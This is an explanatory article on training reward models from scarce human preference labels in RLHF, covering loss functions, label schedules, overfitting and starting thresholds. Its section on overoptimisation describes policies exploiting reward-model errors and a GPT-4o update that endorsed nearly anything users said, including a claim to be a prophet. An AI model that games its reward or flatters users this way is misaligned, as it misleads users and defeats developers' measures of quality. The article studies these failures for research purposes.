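# Training and updating a reward model on few annotations during reinforcement learning

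## The training loop and where its labels come from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the kinds of output that received higher rewards. A short program can compute the reward for a sum with a known answer. No such program exists for judging whether a summary is good or whether a simulated robot's movement looks like a backflip, so RLHF derives the reward from human judgment.

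People cannot judge every output, because a training run may produce millions of them. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments and train a network, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model gives each output a numerical score, which developers use as the reward for the *policy*, the model being trained, such as a language model that writes responses. Each human judgment, usually a choice between two or more outputs, is a *label* (or annotation), and all the labels collected so far in a run make up the *label pool*.

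### Once round the loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built this loop for simulated robots and Atari video games. The software picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy acting in the simulation. It shows each pair to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, the policy trains on the reward model's scores, and later clips show the policy's new behaviour. These steps all ran at the same time. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare a pair, and an experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time.

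Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the loop to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Each labeler read a prompt and picked the best of four outputs. The group used four outputs rather than two because reading the prompt takes the same time either way. They had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but stopped because two good labelers would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as people got used to the changing outputs.

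### From a choice to a score

A choice contains no number, but the policy needs one. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, every item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers A to B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, gives

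$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original language model's outputs. For video clips, Christiano and colleagues summed the score over every step of the clip and put the sums into the same formula.

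Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

If the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, the model predicts a 69% chance that a person prefers A. The loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$ if the person chooses A and $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$ if the person chooses B. (Equal scores would give a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.69$ either way.) The size of the gradient on each score is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen. That probability is 0.31 after a choice of A and 0.69 after a choice of B, so in this example the gradient is more than twice as large after the less expected choice.

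The loss also never reaches zero at any finite gap, which matters when labels are few. If the person chose A, widening the gap from 0.8 to 3 lowers the loss to 0.05, and widening it to 6 lowers it to about 0.002. Repeated training on that one label therefore keeps pushing the scores apart, even if the person had almost no preference.

With four options the same idea applies, and the loss becomes $-\log\left(e^{r_b} / \sum_i e^{r_i}\right)$, where $b$ is the option that the labeler picked. (Ziegler and colleagues print it without the minus sign, which a loss to be minimised needs.)

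### What the policy maximises

With a reward model in hand, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy. Ziegler and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves the policy in small, limited steps. Left alone, however, the policy would drift towards whatever happens to score well, sensible or not. The standard remedy is a penalty on distance from a reference model $\rho$, usually the language model from which the policy started:

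$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an output, $\pi$ the policy, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of $\log\left(\pi(y|x)/\rho(y|x)\right)$: how much more probable the policy has made its outputs than they were under the reference model. In practice the software subtracts the penalty output by output, so the policy trains on

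$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}.$$

For news summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose an output scores 1.2 and the policy is now 150 times as likely to produce it as the reference model. The natural logarithm of 150 is about 5, so the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the final reward is 0.7. When they removed the penalty on a positive-sentiment task, the policy wrote strings of repeated adverbs instead of sentences. They also use the penalty to keep the policy within the range of outputs where the reward model's scores are meaningful.

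Optimizing this objective can also turn a small scoring error into a large error in the policy. For a fixed reward, the optimal policy is $\pi^*(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reward model scores one output half a point too high, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy favours that output over correctly scored ones by an extra factor of $e^{5}$, or about 148. This is an upper limit, because actual runs stop short of the optimum (in one of the group's tests, a clear gap remained after 2 million episodes).

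### Simulated annotators

It is hard to tell whether a policy has really improved when the only measure of quality is more human judgment. Many experiments therefore replace the people with a *simulated annotator*, which is a known reward function or a larger reward model that labels the comparisons. Researchers use only its labels during training, then use its hidden scores to measure how well the policy does.

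Christiano and colleagues used the true reward of each game or robot task in this way, always choosing the clip that had earned more. Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used it to choose the most positive continuation offered. With a smaller, 124-million-parameter policy, training a reward model on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices worked nearly as well as using the classifier's score directly as the reward.

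Both simulated annotators are far more consistent than people. On four-way comparisons, where chance agreement is 25%, pairs of hired labelers in the language experiments agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. The authors, labeling carefully, agreed with one another about 60% of the time. A simulated annotator's preferences can also differ from what people want. In 77% of cases, human judges preferred the sentiment policy trained on 5,000 human labels to the one trained on the review classifier. Results from simulation are good evidence about how a training method behaves, but they probably understate how many human labels it would need.

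### Few labels, many episodes

An *episode* in the language experiments is one prompt with one output from the policy. Each policy trained on 2 million episodes, while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels, which is at most one for every 33 episodes. The style tasks that used 5,000 labels had one for every 400. The 60,000 labels covered only about 50,000 distinct sets of outputs, because 5% of the queries went to five different labelers and the total counts every answer. A choice among four options carries at most two bits, so all the labels together held at most 15 kilobytes of information, while the reward model had hundreds of millions of parameters. Labels were similarly sparse in simulated control and games, where people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment.

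Where a program can check the answer, developers now tend to avoid the problem by rewarding mathematics for the right result and code for passing its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible. But *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) points out that this approach does not cover tasks that are hard to verify, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats human feedback as still necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks. Developers use learned reward models for these tasks because, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the preferences involved are hard to turn into rules. Some training uses both kinds of reward. DeepSeek-R1, best known for training on checkable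 answers, finished with a stage that Lambert describes as a mix of verifiable rewards and preference reward models.

Human labels are expensive and slow to arrive. Lambert estimates that a single human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. At one to ten dollars each, 60,000 labels would cost $60,000 to $600,000, and labeling every one of 2 million episodes would cost $2 million to $20 million. The companies that supply labelers are short of people, and Lambert reports that buyers must book expert work in mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Developers also can't simply stockpile labels, because the most useful ones compare outputs from the current model or a closely related one. Judgments from another AI model cost less than a cent each, and many teams start with them. As a rule of thumb, Lambert considers them less noisy but more biased than human labels, and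 he does not expect them to replace human data fully.

### Offline, batched and online collection

Developers can gather labels at different points in a run. In *offline* collection, they gather all the labels on the original model's outputs before policy training starts, and the reward model then stays fixed. This is the simplest arrangement, but nobody labels the trained policy's outputs.

*Online* collection continues throughout training. The current policy supplies new outputs, people label them, and the software refits the reward model at intervals. Christiano and colleagues found that this kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Ziegler and colleagues used online collection for summarization, pausing the policy whenever the labels fell behind a preset schedule, but found that a bug in any one part of the system broke the whole run. Quality control was also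 harder, because by the time the system had identified a careless labeler, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model.

They recommended *batched* collection as the middle course. The developer labels a batch of outputs, fits the reward model, trains the policy with the reward model frozen, then collects the next batch from the improved policy. Each round leaves time to check the labels and debug one component at a time. Batched collection also suits commercial labeling, where, according to Lambert, labels tend to arrive weekly over a contract of perhaps six weeks.

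### Overfitting, distribution shift and overoptimisation

Three different things can go wrong between the labels and the finished policy, and people often use their names loosely.

A reward model *overfits* when it fits its training labels, including their chance patterns and mistakes, so closely that its predictions on new comparisons get worse. Ziegler and colleagues ran into this when they tried to use one network as both the policy and the reward model. Policy training had 2 million episodes, while reward training had at most 60,000 labels. Keeping the scores accurate meant making many passes through the same labels, which led to overfitting, so they kept two separate networks.

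*Distribution shift* is a growing difference between the outputs the reward model was trained on and those the policy now produces. It can occur without overfitting. In the news-summary task, the share of summaries that began with the article's first three words rose from 10% for the original language model to 78% for the policy after training on 60,000 labels. A reward model trained only on the original summaries might predict new comparisons between them very well but have seen few examples of the kind it would mostly be scoring by the end.

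In *overoptimisation*, the policy's score under the reward model keeps rising while its quality by the true standard falls. Lambert attributes this to the strength of reinforcement learning as an optimiser, which extracts any available reward, whether or not it is deserved. His example, in *Lecture 9* of his course, is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The updated model endorsed nearly anything a user said, including one user's claim to be a god and a prophet. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after its release, although the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

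An overfitted reward model has more errors for the policy to exploit, and distribution shift leads the policy to produce outputs on which nobody has checked the reward model, so both often contribute to overoptimisation. Bad labels are a separate problem, because even a reward model that predicts them perfectly passes the labelers' mistakes on to the policy. Labelers preferred the 60,000-label policy's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were rewarding copied sentences because copying is quick to check.

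## Why a reward model overfits most at the start

The risk of overfitting is greatest in the first rounds, though a reward model can overfit at any point in a run. Early on, the model has millions of parameters for every label, and each mistaken label makes up a noticeable share of the pool. All the labels compare outputs from one policy, and with a fixed amount of training per round, the model passes through the small pool many times. These conditions ease as labels accumulate, but a reward model that keeps its weights from round to round may retain what it memorised early on.

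### Many parameters, few labels

Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model from the 774-million-parameter language model by adding a new final layer. The reward model has about 12,900 parameters per label with all 60,000 labels, and about 7.7 million with only the first 100. The ratio alone doesn't prove the model will overfit, because pretraining has already given most of those parameters useful values, and a short round of training changes them only a little.

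The final layer gives a more exact test. It takes 1,280 numbers, or *features*, that describe the output, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to get the score. If $\phi$ stands for the features and $w$ for the weights, the model ranks a labelled pair correctly when

$$w \cdot (\phi_{\text{chosen}} - \phi_{\text{rejected}}) > 0.$$

Each label therefore sets one condition on 1,280 adjustable weights. If the feature differences are linearly independent (none of them is a weighted sum of the others), some choice of weights meets every condition, whichever output the labeler picked in each pair. Up to 1,280 feature differences can be linearly independent. The final layer alone could then fit 100 labels chosen by coin flip as perfectly as 100 careful judgments, so a perfect fit to a small pool is no evidence that the model has learned what people prefer.

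With more than 1,280 labels, the final layer alone no longer has this guarantee, but training can also adjust the layers beneath it. In the longest training runs in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), the models memorised every comparison in the training set.

Small pools also contain misleading patterns. Even if a feature has nothing to do with preference, there is about a 6% chance that the preferred outputs in 100 comparisons will split at least as unevenly as 60–40 between those with more of the feature and those with less. Among 1,280 irrelevant features, roughly 70 would show such a split on average. With 10,000 comparisons, a 60–40 split would almost never arise by chance.

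### Noisy labels

The calculation so far assumes that people know which output they prefer, but they often disagree. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) cites average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labelers, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

To find the doubtful labels, researchers trained ten reward models on the same human comparisons of chatbot replies, each time in a different random order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected reply's score from the chosen reply's and averaged the result over the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, which means the models on average scored the rejected reply higher even after training on the opposite label. In one such pair, a user had asked how to study efficiently for a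 test, and the labeler had chosen "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice.

The group next sorted the training pairs by average gap, split them into ten equal parts, and trained a fresh reward model on each part. Models trained on either of the two lowest parts did worse than chance on held-out comparisons. Models trained on the next two parts scored about 50%. When the group reversed the labels in the two lowest parts, training on them improved held-out accuracy, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong.

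This evidence is partly circular, because the group used reward models to decide which labels to doubt. As an outside check, they had GPT-4 relabel a held-out set. Its labels matched the originals on 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps but on only 16% of the 500 with the lowest. GPT-4 also makes mistakes, but a difference that large is hard to explain if the original labels were equally reliable throughout.

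Wrong labels do the most harm when the pool is small. One wrong label among 100 may be the only label for its kind of prompt, in which case nothing in the pool contradicts it. A larger pool is more likely to contain similar comparisons with correct labels.

Cleaning the labels would not eliminate overfitting, though. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the tenth of the data with the clearest preferences, the training loss fell quickly to zero while the held-out loss rose. They concluded that the model had learned surface patterns in these easy examples.

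### First labels from one policy

At the start of a run, people can label outputs from only one policy. Two of its outputs for the same prompt are often similar, which makes it harder to choose between them. Ziegler and colleagues named such pairs as a major source of disagreement, even between labelers who understood the task the same way. The first labels are therefore likely to be noisy as well as few.

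The first labels also contain little information about behaviour that the initial policy rarely shows. In the Reddit task, the original language model began 1.3% of its summaries with the post's first three words, while the policy trained on 60,000 labels did so 28.3% of the time. If the original model's four outputs per query were independent, only about 5% of the first queries would have included such a summary, or about five in a pool of 100 labels.

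Holding back some of the first labels for testing doesn't expose this weakness, because those labels come from the same policy as the rest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, calls using preference data from other policies a major bottleneck.

How much this matters depends on the task. When Ziegler and colleagues compared offline and online collection with the same number of labels, human judges had no clear preference between the results on the two style tasks. For summaries, they preferred the online results about two-thirds of the time.

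*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied the loop over several rounds, using a simulated annotator as the true standard. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round as the reward models came closer to that standard, although the gains began to level off after three rounds. This pattern is consistent with a reward model being least reliable in the first round, though the experiment measured the damage to the policy and did not measure overfitting directly.

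### Unbounded scores from a single comparison

The Bradley-Terry loss worsens overfitting when data is sparse. Suppose that output B has won its only comparison, against output C. The loss on that label keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, so the best fit is an infinite gap. If output A had won 60 of 100 comparisons against C, the best fit would put A ahead of C by only $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$, even though A has 100 times as many comparisons as B.

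The gap between the two scores grows more slowly as it widens, because the slope of the loss, $-1/(1+e^{d})$ at a gap of $d$, approaches zero. If small gradient steps change only this gap, starting from equal scores, the training needed to reach a gap of $d$ is proportional to $d + e^{d} - 1$. A gap of 6 takes about 18 times as much training as a gap of 3. Most of the excess confidence therefore comes from training on the same label many times.

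Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, traced both overfitting and overoptimisation to this property of the loss. Their example has three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data contain a thousand comparisons between options 1 and 2, but only one between options 1 and 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, option 3 has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it does, its fitted score is infinitely higher than option 1's, and a policy that chooses the highest-scoring option picks option 3, whose true reward is 0.

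They also proved more generally that, for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-option problem in which full fitting makes the expected loss on new comparisons arbitrarily large with a probability of at least 0.09. This bound comes from multiplying the chance that the rare pair appears exactly once (at least 0.36) by the chance that the worse option wins (more than 0.26). With more options there are more rare pairs, and the probability can come close to 1.

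The proof uses a deliberately difficult case in which every option has its own free score. A neural network is more constrained, because changing the score of one output also changes the scores of similar ones. But language data are so sparse that most outputs appear in only one query. The unbounded fit can also occur in a network. If some set of final-layer weights ranks every pair in the pool as labeled, doubling those weights doubles every gap and lowers the loss again. The previous calculation showed that such weights can exist for any small pool, even one full of wrong labels.

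### The effect of one gradient step

Stopping early gives very different scores from full fitting. Theorem 3.1 in Zhu and colleagues' paper describes the first step exactly. Suppose that all options start with equal scores and the model takes one gradient step on the whole dataset. For any two options $a$ and $a'$,

$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(a') = \alpha\left[\left(n_+(a) - n_-(a)\right) - \left(n_+(a') - n_-(a')\right)\right],$$

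where $n_+$ counts an option's wins, $n_-$ counts its losses, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The reason is simple. When all scores are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance for every comparison, so every win raises a score by the same amount and every loss lowers it by the same amount. (The gradient also contains the constants 1/2 and 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The theorem absorbs them into $\alpha$.)

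Output A has 60 wins and 40 losses, for a net total of 20. Output B has one win and no losses, for a net total of 1. After one step, A therefore scores $19\alpha$ more than B. If $\alpha$ is 0.02, A's score has risen by 0.40 and B's by 0.02. If both outputs faced the same opponent, fitting the scores fully would reverse this order, because B's score would grow without limit.

Net wins are a crude measure of quality. A record of 60–40 scores higher than 10–0, although the second looks more impressive, and an output that lost its only comparison scores higher than one with 40 wins and 60 losses. Zhu and colleagues describe the effect as a penalty on rarely compared options, but the formula keeps those options close to their starting score. This prevents undeserved high scores, which are the errors a policy is most likely to exploit, but they acknowledge that the estimate after one step may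 still be far from the truth. Their data-smoothing algorithm is meant to keep this protection over longer training.

A single step is also much less than a full pass through the data. At the batch size of 32 that Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries, one pass through 60,000 labels takes 1,875 steps. After the first step the scores are no longer equal, so the theorem doesn't apply exactly. The theorem explains why light training favours well-supported scores, but it can't determine the best number of passes.

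### How often training reuses the first labels

In a growing pool, the oldest labels get the most training. Suppose that the pool gains 100 labels a round, and that after each delivery the developer trains the reward model on 50 random batches of 16. Each round then uses 800 labels, counting repeats, while the pool in round $t$ holds $100t$. The number of passes in that round is

$$\frac{50 \times 16}{100t} = \frac{8}{t}.$$

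Round one goes through the first 100 labels 8 times. Round two adds 4 passes, round three adds 2.7, and round ten adds 0.8. By the end of round ten, training has used each of the first hundred labels

$$8\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{10}\right) \approx 23.4$$

times on average. The tenth hundred have had only 0.8 passes. The first hundred make up 10% of the final pool but account for 29% of all the training.

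If the developer delays all updates until the pool holds 400 labels, training starts in round four, and the first hundred labels receive $8(1/4 + 1/5 + \dots + 1/10) \approx 8.8$ passes.

| Labels, by order of arrival | Average passes by round ten, updating from round one | Average passes by round ten, waiting for 400 labels |
|---|---|---|
| First hundred | 23.4 | 8.8 |
| Second hundred | 15.4 | 8.8 |
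| Third hundred | 11.4 | 8.8 |
| Fourth hundred | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Fifth hundred | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Tenth hundred | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Waiting changes the number of passes only for the first 300 labels. It works because the first hundred labels get nearly two-thirds of their 23.4 passes in rounds one to three, while the pool is still tiny.

These figures assume that every batch is a uniform random sample from the whole pool, that no label leaves the pool or goes into a test set, and that each round has 50 batches however large the pool is. They also assume that the developer doesn't make up the skipped training later. Running the 150 missed batches in round four would add 6 passes and bring the first 400 labels to 14.8 passes each. The last assumption is that the weights carry over between rounds. If the developer restarts the reward model each time, as Ziegler and colleagues did, the count begins again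 with every new model.

With random sampling, about 45% of the labels that arrive in round ten don't appear in any of that round's batches, so the reward model can have trained more than 20 times on an early mistake without having trained on the newest correction.

Twenty-three passes in a growing pool carry less risk of overfitting than 23 passes through a fixed set of 100 labels, because later rounds mix the old labels with new ones that may contradict them. The first round lacks this protection because all 8 of its passes go through the same 100 labels.

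### How general is the one-epoch limit?

Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model for a single epoch to avoid overfitting. Several later experiments support that choice. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on comparisons of chatbot replies. They labeled each comparison by randomly sampling a winner from the Bradley-Terry probabilities given by a larger reward model. With the ordinary loss, all three models began to overfit after one or two epochs.

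Held-out loss can worsen even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose a model ranks 70% of new pairs correctly. If every score gap is 1, its average loss is 0.61. If training widens every gap to 5, accuracy stays at 70%, but the loss rises to 1.51 because the model now assigns a very high probability to its wrong rankings. Zhu and colleagues saw a mild version of this on Reddit summaries. Held-out accuracy fell little, but the policy trained on the ordinary reward model earned noticeably less true reward than the policy trained on the reward model with data smoothing.

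*What do Reward Models Memorize?* reports newer evidence from two preference datasets, PRISM and COMMUNITY. Held-out accuracy was highest after one epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY. It was slightly lower after three epochs and substantially lower after longer runs. On PRISM, the training loss also fell sharply at the start of each new epoch. This is a sign of memorisation, because from the second epoch on the model is seeing comparisons it has already trained on.

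Having many comparisons doesn't seem to remove the risk of overfitting. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a Cohere language model, describes high memorisation in its reward models and a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second epoch over the same data. Cohere therefore trained in two stages on different data, and used only one epoch in the first stage even though it had about 4 million comparisons.

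However, *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a test suite for reward models, lists several recent projects with strong results from two or more epochs, though it calls one epoch common practice. One of those projects built the Skywork dataset by selecting 80,000 preferences from existing collections. Careful selection may have removed some of the bad labels that make a second pass harmful, but a strong benchmark score doesn't show that two passes were better than one.

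The evidence on model size is limited. Zhu and colleagues saw overfitting at all three model sizes they tested. Developers of much larger models have mostly followed the one-epoch rule without testing it. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model for one epoch because, they wrote, such models are known to overfit beyond that. One of the two sources they cited was Zhu and colleagues' experiment, so their choice adds little independent support.

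The learning rate probably matters as much as the number of epochs, because a lower rate moves the scores less on each pass. In the one-comparison example above, halving the rate doubles the number of passes needed to reach a given gap. Zhu and colleagues used a single rate of $10^{-5}$. *RLBFF* tried rates from $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ but trained its Bradley-Terry model for only one epoch. Neither experiment shows whether a lower rate prevents overfitting or only delays it.

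Generative reward models can also perform best before the end of the first epoch. These models write out their reasoning before giving a judgment, and developers can train them by reinforcement learning. *RLBFF* trained one for three epochs on about 33,000 examples, but the best settings it reports include step 170. With 128 prompts per step, one epoch takes about 258 steps, so the selected version had completed only about two-thirds of its first epoch.

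Repeating data may still be less harmful for a generative reward model. The model generates eight new judgments for each prompt on every pass, so a second pass doesn't repeat exactly the same training text. But the labels are the same, and the *RLBFF* result doesn't show that a second or third pass helped.

One epoch is therefore a sensible default for a Bradley-Terry reward model, but not a fixed limit. None of these experiments started with about a hundred labels and added more, so applying their results to the start of an online run is an extrapolation. There is more reason to be cautious about extra epochs at that stage, because a smaller pool is easier to memorise.

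### Why one network could not do both jobs

Repeated passes were also why Ziegler and colleagues failed to combine the policy and the reward model in one network. Combining them was attractive because both start from the same language model, and a single network could process each output once rather than twice. The group also hoped that policy training would strengthen the reward model, making it harder for the policy to exploit.

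The obstacle was that the policy had 2 million episodes, while the pool of labels was much smaller. In a shared network, every policy update also changes the parameters that the reward score depends on, so reward training has to continue alongside policy training or the scores become less accurate.

If the network trained on one label for each policy episode, it would go through the 60,000 labels about 33 times. To use each label only once, it could train on just one label for every 33 episodes, so the reward task would have very little influence on the shared parameters.

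Ziegler and colleagues made several attempts but report no measurements of the failed runs, so their account doesn't show how quickly overfitting appeared. Separate networks let the developer stop training the reward model after one pass while the policy continues to learn.

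## Collecting the first labels and deciding when to start

The first decision in a run is how many labels to collect before the policy trains on the reward model's scores. If training starts too early, the policy learns from scores that are little better than random, and the next labels compare outputs from a policy that has moved in a poor direction. But with a fixed labeling budget, collecting more labels on the starting policy's outputs leaves fewer for the trained policy's outputs.

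No single number of initial labels works across tasks. Researchers have started policy training after as few as 10 labels and as many as 90,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated annotator for text. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained policies to play nine video games. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated robots on labels that included errors. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) trained policies from fixed recordings of behaviour.

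| Experiment | Task | What one label is | Labels before policy training | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Continuing fiction in a set style | A person's choice among four texts | Up to 20,000 | Similar results from 5,000 upwards, worse below |
| Gao and colleagues | Following written instructions | A simulated choice between two texts | Up to 90,000 | Reward models near chance below about 2,000 |
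| Ibarz and colleagues | Nine Atari games | A choice between two 1.7-second clips, mostly simulated | 83 to 500 | Progress in most games, with many more labels arriving later |
| Cheng and colleagues | A simulated robot doing backflips | A student's choice between two clips | 10 | Consecutive backflips after 100 labels in total |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mazes and a simulated running robot | The true reward for one step | 64, 200 or 400 | Little difference |

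Most of the larger label counts come from offline collection, where no labels are added later. In the Atari and robot experiments, more labels are collected during training, and these can correct the reward model's early mistakes.

### Starting thresholds for text

On both style tasks, human judges were almost indifferent between policies trained on 5,000 and 20,000 labels, choosing the 20,000-label policy 52% of the time for cheerfulness and 53% for vivid description. Ziegler and colleagues saw worse results below 5,000 labels, but 5,000 isn't a sharp threshold. A policy trained on 2,500 labels for vivid description did badly, which they attributed to randomness in reinforcement learning, and they considered 2,500 labels enough for sentiment. They had no estimate of how much results vary between training runs. So 5,000 labels were enough for two fairly easy tasks, but the true minimum could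 be lower.

The summarization runs, which used online collection, are harder to interpret. On Reddit posts, judges preferred the policy trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 15,000 in 79% of cases, but to the one trained on 30,000 in only 40%. On news articles, the 60,000-label policy beat the 30,000-label one 62% of the time and narrowly lost to the 15,000-label one. More labels should not help and hurt so irregularly, so differences between individual runs probably explain much of the pattern.

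The clearest evidence for a minimum number of labels comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on a broad range of instructions. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them brought little true reward. To test whether small datasets simply allowed too few training steps, they trained for four epochs instead of one, which didn't change the policy's true score. One epoch on four times as many labels worked substantially better.

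That threshold depends on the setting. The simulated annotator never made random mistakes, so human labelers might need to supply more than 2,000 comparisons. A narrow task such as cheerful fiction might need fewer than a mixture of many kinds of instruction would. Surprisingly, larger reward models didn't pass the threshold much earlier than small ones. This contradicted other internal results at OpenAI, and the group warned that it might be an artefact of their set-up.

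Later work changes the expected benefit of extra labels but doesn't establish the minimum number needed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and collected up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in true reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed between the policy and its starting point.

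The logarithm comes from a simple limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the labels contain no information about any others. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ random responses exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ in expectation. Allowing for the fact that only a share $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt, Aouad and colleagues proved that the gain $\Delta$ satisfies

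$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

If the KL limit isn't constraining the policy, going from 5,000 to 20,000 labels raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 8%, which fits the near-tie on the style tasks.

The formula allows some gain from any number of labels, but it is an upper bound, and a reward model trained on few labels can fall well short of it. The proof that some choice of comparisons and reward model achieves a gain of this order requires $p\sqrt{2M} \ge 4$, or $M \ge 8/p^2$, which means at least 800 comparisons if $p = 0.1$ and 3,200 if $p = 0.05$. Developers can't use this requirement to decide when to start, because it is a condition of the proof and they have no obvious way to measure $p$ for a real task. It also doesn't settle whether the flat stretch below 2,000 comparisons would recur with newer models.

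### Starting thresholds in games and simulated control

The full Atari schedule had 500 labels at the start and another 6,300 during training. Ibarz and colleagues also tried schedules with a half, a quarter and a sixth as many labels. The smallest began with 83 labels and ended with a total of 1,133. Combined with demonstrations, even this schedule beat pure imitation of a human player in six of the nine games. But they reduced the initial and later labels by the same proportion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting with 83 labels from the effect of having fewer overall.

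More labels did not always help. Without demonstrations, halving the full label schedule raised the score in Beamrider and Q*bert, lowered it in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest, and left Pong unchanged.

The number of labels can also overstate how much useful information the reward model gets. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so many pairs of clips contained no points and the simulated annotator labeled them equal. For such tasks, the starting threshold should probably be based only on comparisons where the annotator preferred one clip.

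The smallest starting number in the table comes from an experiment with five students who knew nothing about robotics. They labeled clips in sessions of 10, and nearly 40% of their choices disagreed with a reward function written by experts. The robot still learned consecutive backflips from 100 labels, but Cheng and colleagues had added a filter to discard or reverse suspicious labels. An ordinary reward model did much worse on the same task. The result is encouraging for simple simulated bodies with frequent new labels, but it covers only one task.

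Zhang and colleagues varied the number of initial labels. In their setting, called offline control, the policy learns from a fixed recording of past behaviour with the rewards removed. The developer obtains the true reward for selected steps, fits a reward model to these labels, and uses the model to fill in the missing rewards. The first steps to be labelled were chosen at random. The software then chose further steps in batches of 64, favouring those where the reward model was uncertain and from which the policy could reach valuable states.

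They measured how many labels a policy needed to reach 80% of the return possible with every reward revealed. Starting with 64, 200 or 400 random labels, the running robot needed labels on 0.30%, 0.33% and 0.36% of the recorded states. For the large maze, the figures were 0.060%, 0.064% and 0.067%. The robot's recording has about 200,000 steps, so if nearly every step has its own state, the total rose from roughly 600 labels to 720. Starting with 336 more random labels therefore added only about 120 to the total, so the random labels were less useful than chosen ones but still reduced the number of chosen ones needed.

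This result is weak evidence for starting a language model run with 64 comparisons. A comparison shows only which reward is higher, without the amount that a direct reward label gives. Ibarz and colleagues point out that rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same comparison label as rewards of 10 and 100. If the reward is a weighted sum of eight known features, eight suitable error-free reward labels determine every weight, because they form eight equations. Eight comparisons give only eight inequalities, which many sets of weights can satisfy. In a small test environment with eight known features, Zhang and colleagues reached 95% of the full-feedback return with 12 labels.

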